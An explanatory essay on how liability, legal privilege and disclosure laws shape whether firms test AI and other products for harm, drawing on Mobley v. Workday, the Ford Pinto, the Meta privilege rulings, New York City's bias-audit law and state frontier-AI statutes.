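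Agencies followed the order. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rule. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organizations that receive its funding, and in January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed dropping its rule for housing.

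An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue over disparate impact under federal employment law. States have also added rules. In July 2024, New York told insurers to test AI for bias and, if they found a disproportionate effect, to look for a less biased alternative (Newsday, *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*). Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims (Jordan Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

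Suppose a company with a biased model faces a 10 percent chance of federal action, a 5 percent chance of state action and a 15 percent chance of a serious private suit in a given year. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 27 percent. Without federal action, it falls to about 19 percent, which is still a substantial legal risk.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched private case concerns Workday, whose software helps employers sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and every employer rejected him (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Some applicants received rejections within hours. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers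 decide whom to reject.

The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case and cited its guidance on AI, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The suit continued without the agency's support, and in May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join it as a group. More than 15,000 have done so.

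Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, as HR Dive reported. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court sides with Workday, the largest group of claims could fail.

In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed, partly because the applicants say Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. She rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that a company that screens applicants for an employer can be directly liable for its own discrimination. This matters to anyone who sells a model. UnitedHealth, for example, also answered in 2019 that its customers could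 deal with the consequences.

Mobley and the other applicants still have to show that Workday's tools harmed them, and they have little data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records because she found that it did not control them. Obermeyer and colleagues could prove bias because a hospital gave them the scores and data on the patients' later health, but nobody has given the applicants equivalent data.

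Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the applicants' request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also points out that the applicants' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages.

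Another of Workday's arguments is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications fail anyway. The company says applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. In 2024 employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications and made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. Rejections would be common at both kinds of employer even if the tools halved some group's chances. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age and race, with the features on and off.

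Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

The case shows that a company can still face a very large claim after federal agencies withdraw, but it doesn't show whether companies test or repair their models less than before. The best-documented repairs all predate the order, and a company that cuts back on testing has no reason to announce it. A fall in known repairs could mean either that companies are fixing fewer models or that fewer outsiders are checking.

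<!-- Note for the editor: No source pages were supplied for the Amazon, Twitter and Facebook hate speech cases, the 2019 Northeastern study, Rakova and colleagues, the federal rule changes after April 2025 or Meta's 2022 revenue. Those passages, the three obstacles in Ali and colleagues and the account of how Meta's system adjusts its auctions rest on general knowledge and should be checked before publication. Three points still need research: whether the lending and housing proposals became final, what Meta did with its system after June 27, 2026, and whether any study measures bias testing before and after the April 2025 order. The column headings of the Guidehouse table were missing, so the reading of 80.1 and 56.8 percent as the targets is an inference. -->

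## What firms choose to test, record and disclose

Testing a model carries the same legal risk as writing down the expected penalty for a violation, because either can prove that a company knew about the harm. A company that never tests can say it didn't know, which often weakens the victims' case. Ignorance isn't always a defense, because some laws apply whatever the company knew, and a court may decide that a careful company would have tested.

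### When testing costs a firm more than it saves

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a firm's new chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, which would do $100 million in harm. A test would reveal the problem, and a partial repair would reduce the harm to $40 million. But the test report would make it easier for victims to win a lawsuit, and a jury that saw the report would award three times the actual harm.

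| | No test | Test and partial repair |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the problem exists | $100 million | $40 million |
| Chance that victims win | 20% | 60% |
| Damages if they win | $100 million | $120 million |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $8 million |
| Expected damages | $4 million | $14.4 million |

The last two rows reflect the 20 percent chance that the problem exists. Testing prevents $12 million in expected harm but adds $10.4 million to the firm's expected damages. A firm that counts only its own costs therefore won't test, even if the test is free.

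If the firm could remove all the harm cheaply, it would have a good reason to test, since testing would let it reduce its expected damages from $4 million to zero. The incentive against testing is therefore strongest when the misbehavior is profitable, because removing all the harm may also remove much of the revenue.

Courts can weaken the incentive not to test by punishing deliberate ignorance. If victims of an untested chatbot also had a 60 percent chance of winning triple damages, a firm that skipped the test would expect to pay $36 million in damages, and testing would be much cheaper than not testing.

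### What Ford knew about the Pinto

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe, disfiguring injuries.

According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), Ford had crash-tested the Pinto and found that its fuel tank could break open at 21 miles per hour. The results reached the executives who approved production. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision like the one in the case. Harley Copp, who had run the crash tests, testified that management went ahead with production without the improvements to save money.

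The jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the result. Because the appeals court was reviewing a verdict for the victims, it described the evidence in the light most favorable to them.

Ford's own tests helped the victims prove that the company knew about the danger. But a carmaker that ran no crash tests would also have looked careless. The results hurt Ford mainly because it sold the car without acting on them.

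The Pinto case is better known for another document, a cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford delayed safety improvements for eight years because the analysis found them unprofitable. Ford staff wrote it in 1973, after the Pinto was already on sale, and sent it to federal regulators. It dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered the whole US market rather than only the Pinto.

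The memo compared the cost of an $11 improvement to each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, about $137 million, with the benefit of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, which it put at $49.5 million. It valued each death at $200,000, a figure from the regulators. The $49.5 million was an estimate of costs to society, not of what Ford expected to pay victims in court.

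The memo therefore doesn't show that Ford compared the cost of repairing the Pinto with the cost of settling lawsuits. That doesn't clear the company, because the appeals court relied on other evidence, including the crash tests, Copp's testimony and a 1971 report on how much Ford could save by postponing fuel-system improvements across its cars.

The Pinto's safety record was also less unusual than its reputation suggests. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reviews figures from the legal scholar Gary Schwartz. Each year, the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. But in a rough comparison of deaths in rear-end fires, its rate was about 22 percent higher than that of similar cars.

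### How jurors react to a cost analysis

Schwartz believed that many companies avoid weighing safety against cost because juries find it unconscionable, even though California's highest court had encouraged manufacturers to do it. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested how jurors react to this weighing by asking almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident. The accounts differed in whether and how the carmaker had compared the costs and benefits of a safety measure.

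The participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had made such a comparison. *Corporate Risk Analysis* found that even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. Companies that placed a higher value on a life faced larger penalties, apparently because participants used that value as a starting point for the award.

Suppose a repair costs $20 million and would save ten lives. A company that values a life at $1 million rejects the repair because the lives saved are worth $10 million by its figure, while a company that values a life at $4 million makes the repair because they are worth $40 million. The second company protects more people, but if someone dies from a danger that it judged too expensive to remove, its higher figure may, perversely, increase the damages award.

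Viscusi cites real verdicts that fit this pattern. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analyzed the costs of fire deaths and design changes. A judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $1 billion. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy died when a minivan's rear door opened. Chrysler had calculated that a better latch would cost 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. An appeals court overturned that award in 2001.

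Mock jurors answering a survey don't hear witnesses or debate with 11 other people, so their awards may differ from those of a real jury. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) found that award sizes also depended on how lawyers presented the analysis at trial. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticized related experiments by Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie as a poor basis for changing what juries do.

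In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun wrote that the result was unsurprising after the outcry over the Ford Pinto, though he repeated the mistaken story that the $11 improvement was for that car. The experiments support the claim that a written analysis can hurt a company in court, but they did not examine whether companies respond by doing less analysis.

### What legal privilege protects

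A company can reduce the risk of testing by involving lawyers. Legal privilege keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of evidence if their purpose is legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an engineer who measures how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice can't make the result secret by copying a lawyer on an email. A company has a stronger claim to privilege if its lawyers design the test in order to advise it. Workday was allowed to withhold bias tests that its lawyers had designed for that purpose.

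Attorney-client privilege doesn't cover business advice, even from a lawyer, and a company can lose the privilege by sharing protected communications with outsiders. The crime-fraud exception also removes it when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. In another case involving Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that the exception covers advice that helps with a planned or continuing scheme. A company can still consult a lawyer in confidence about something it has already done.

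### Advice to Meta's researchers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law over harm to teenagers. Meta handed over four documents in which its researchers discussed advice from its lawyers, then claimed privilege and asked for them back. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled against the company on October 23, 2025 (*District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*).

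According to her order, two documents described legal advice to remove research findings showing Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a planned presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers saw. All four dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits in California.

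Williams rejected the District's argument that Meta had given up privilege through its public statements and its researchers' testimony. But she found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice to "obfuscate its potential liability", and treated that as misconduct under the crime-fraud exception. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof, and Williams said she was not deciding whether Meta had committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct.

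Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025). Meta asked Williams to reconsider, but she refused in January 2026 and accused the company of using "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the documents (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026).

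Two California courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents that month. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported the federal decision, and *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, 2026), which supported Meta's appeal, describes both. The federal court considered sworn statements from employees and found that the versions from before and after the advice still existed. The state court held that lawyers may advise a company in confidence on what to research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

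The District's highest court refused to intervene on July 16, 2026. It would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Her order stands, but the appeals court did not say it would have made the same decision.

The California approach gives companies a clearer rule than a standard based on "obfuscating" liability, because "obfuscating" could describe a lawyer who tells a researcher to destroy a finding or one who asks the researcher to correct an exaggeration. The weakness of the California approach is that it lets lawyers advise a company in confidence not to do the research at all, so the evidence is never created.

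Courts can give plaintiffs a firm's research while still protecting its lawyers' advice. In May 2026, federal magistrate judge Peter Kang ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck that its lawyers had wanted changed, but let it withhold the lawyers' messages, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). A jury can then compare the versions without reading the advice. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reported that in August another federal judge refused to let Meta use privilege to broadly block a former researcher from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his work.

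In September a federal judge ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The hats may have been a joke, but a company that marks ordinary research as privileged makes it harder for courts to find out what it knew.

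Companies can have honest reasons for keeping research private. A senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that outsiders had misinterpreted leaked research and would do so again, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The risk of misinterpretation is a reason to explain results carefully or limit who sees them, but not to avoid the research.

### New York City's bias audits

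Lawmakers can counter the incentive against testing by requiring tests. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify job candidates (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

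For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices from only 13.

These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a notice may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have emailed the notice to candidates or put it on a page that the students didn't find. Or it may have chosen not to publish an audit with unfavorable results.

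The most troublesome possibility is that the employer decided the law did not apply. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same model, then, and only one has to audit it. Outsiders can't check how much weight an employer gives the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

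Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit can cost far more. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, and publishing an audit does not protect an employer from liability under other laws. Some auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

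The published results fit that account. Only nine of 386 adverse impact ratios were below the traditional warning threshold of 0.80. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.80 before the study began, for reasons unknown outside the company.

The study was done only a few months after the law took effect, and its sample leaned toward employers of graduates. But enforcement was still weak two years later. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticized the city for relying on complaints and recommended that it look for violations itself, according to Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144*. Job seekers are unlikely to complain about a missing audit when they can't tell whether the law required one.

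### Calling the hotlines

Employees may notice harm even if their firm runs no tests. US law requires public companies to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report accounting problems, and many companies use the same hotline for other misconduct. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) tested whether such hotlines work by sending nearly 250 firms four inquiries each, asking what to do about accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination.

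Soltes met at least one obstacle at 20 percent of the firms, such as a disconnected phone line, a bounced email or a link to the wrong website. But more than 90 percent of firms responded in good time. They answered questions about harassment and discrimination as readily as those about financial misconduct, although the law on hotlines focuses on accounting.

Thirteen percent of firms explicitly discouraged callers from remaining anonymous. Firms with many recent violations, or with characteristics that predict weak internal controls, were more likely to do this. A firm may want a name so that it can ask further questions, but an employee who fears dismissal may then say nothing.

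A firm that replies promptly to a report may still fail to investigate it. Soltes cites an audit manager at the security company ADT who wrote that the company had failed to follow up on more than seven calls about one scheme over two years. The scheme cost ADT over $100,000, and the manager thought a proper response to the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. ADT was the victim in that case, so it had a financial reason to investigate. Soltes did not test how firms respond to a caller who reports a harmful but profitable product.

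Soltes suggests that investigators call a firm's hotline themselves before giving it credit for a good compliance program. This takes little effort and would catch a dead phone line, but not a firm that takes a report and ignores it.

### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that force large AI developers to disclose some safety problems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees with safety responsibilities who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

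New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

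Incident reports cover only what a company notices. An outside auditor can ask why the company noticed nothing, but auditors depend on the company's records. No audits under the Illinois law have taken place yet.

Like most developers' own safety policies, these laws leave out most profitable misbehavior. California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the use of a weapon that a model helped to build. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations would probably not qualify, and neither would scam ads, sexualized images or biased hiring. The laws apply to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so they may not cover companies such as Upstart and Workday at all.

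SB 53 also does little to protect an employee who reports one of these everyday harms. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but it may not cover someone who reports a harm that no law clearly forbids.

### The FTC's demands

Federal consumer law covers more of these harms, because the FTC can investigate any unfair or deceptive business practice. In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

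Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC is not known to have accused either company of breaking the law.

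A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal documents that no disclosure law covers, like those that exposed Meta's handling of scam ads, but not the results of tests it never ran. A company that has studied its chatbot's effect on lonely users therefore has more to hand over than a competitor that hasn't, and may face harder questions as a result. Investigators can partly make up for this by having executives testify about why they didn't study the effect.

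### Whether disclosure duties discourage testing

A duty to disclose test results can make a company less willing to run tests. Suppose a test has an 80 percent chance of a good result, which the company could advertise to earn $5 million, and a 20 percent chance of a bad one, which would cost it $30 million if made public. If the company can choose what to publish, it withholds a bad result and gains an average of $4 million from the test. If it must publish either result, it loses an average of $2 million, so it does not run the test.

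The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2012) argue in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that consumers gain from compulsory disclosure if companies already have the information, but that companies may gather more of it if they can stay silent about bad results. Which effect is larger depends on the product. Voluntary disclosure works badly if companies use what they learn only for advertising, and better if they also fix the problems they hide.

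A law can in principle avoid the problem by requiring the test as well as the disclosure. New York City tried this but let employers decide whether they had to test. SB 53 has a similar weakness. A developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own published framework, so it has a reason to promise only the tests it is sure to run.

Another remedy is to keep the results of voluntary tests out of court. In the medical-advice chatbot example, victims would then have a 20 percent chance of winning $40 million if the problem existed. The firm's expected damages would be $1.6 million with a test and partial repair, and $4 million without a test. It would therefore test if the test and repair together cost less than $2.4 million on average. Victims would collect less in court but would be better off, because expected harm would fall by $12 million.

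Under a broader protection, a firm could run the test, hide the report and repair nothing. Its expected damages would stay at $4 million, and victims would lose the best evidence that it had knowingly left them at risk. The applicants suing Workday already have trouble proving bias without its test data, and the protection would put more people in their position.

US lending law addresses this danger by protecting a lender's tests of its own compliance, but only if the lender takes steps to correct any likely violation it finds. The protection covers only information that the lender creates for the test, for example by sending people to pose as borrowers, and not statistical analysis of its existing loan files. Much of the testing that Upstart let its monitor publish would probably not have qualified.

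Lawmakers could extend this protection to tests of AI models and set a deadline for repairs. A firm that fixed the problem in time could keep the report out of court, but a firm that left the model running unchanged would have to give the report to the people the model harmed. Partial repairs like the one in the example would be the hardest cases, because someone would have to decide how much remaining harm is acceptable.

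<!-- Note for the editor: No source pages were supplied for SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, the FTC demands, Polinsky and Shavell, or the self-test privilege in lending law. Those passages, the figures and date of the 1973 Ford memo, and the 2001 reversal of the Chrysler award rest on general knowledge or news summaries and should be checked before publication. Viscusi's award figures for each scenario were not available, so the section reports only the design, the sample size and the direction of the results. -->
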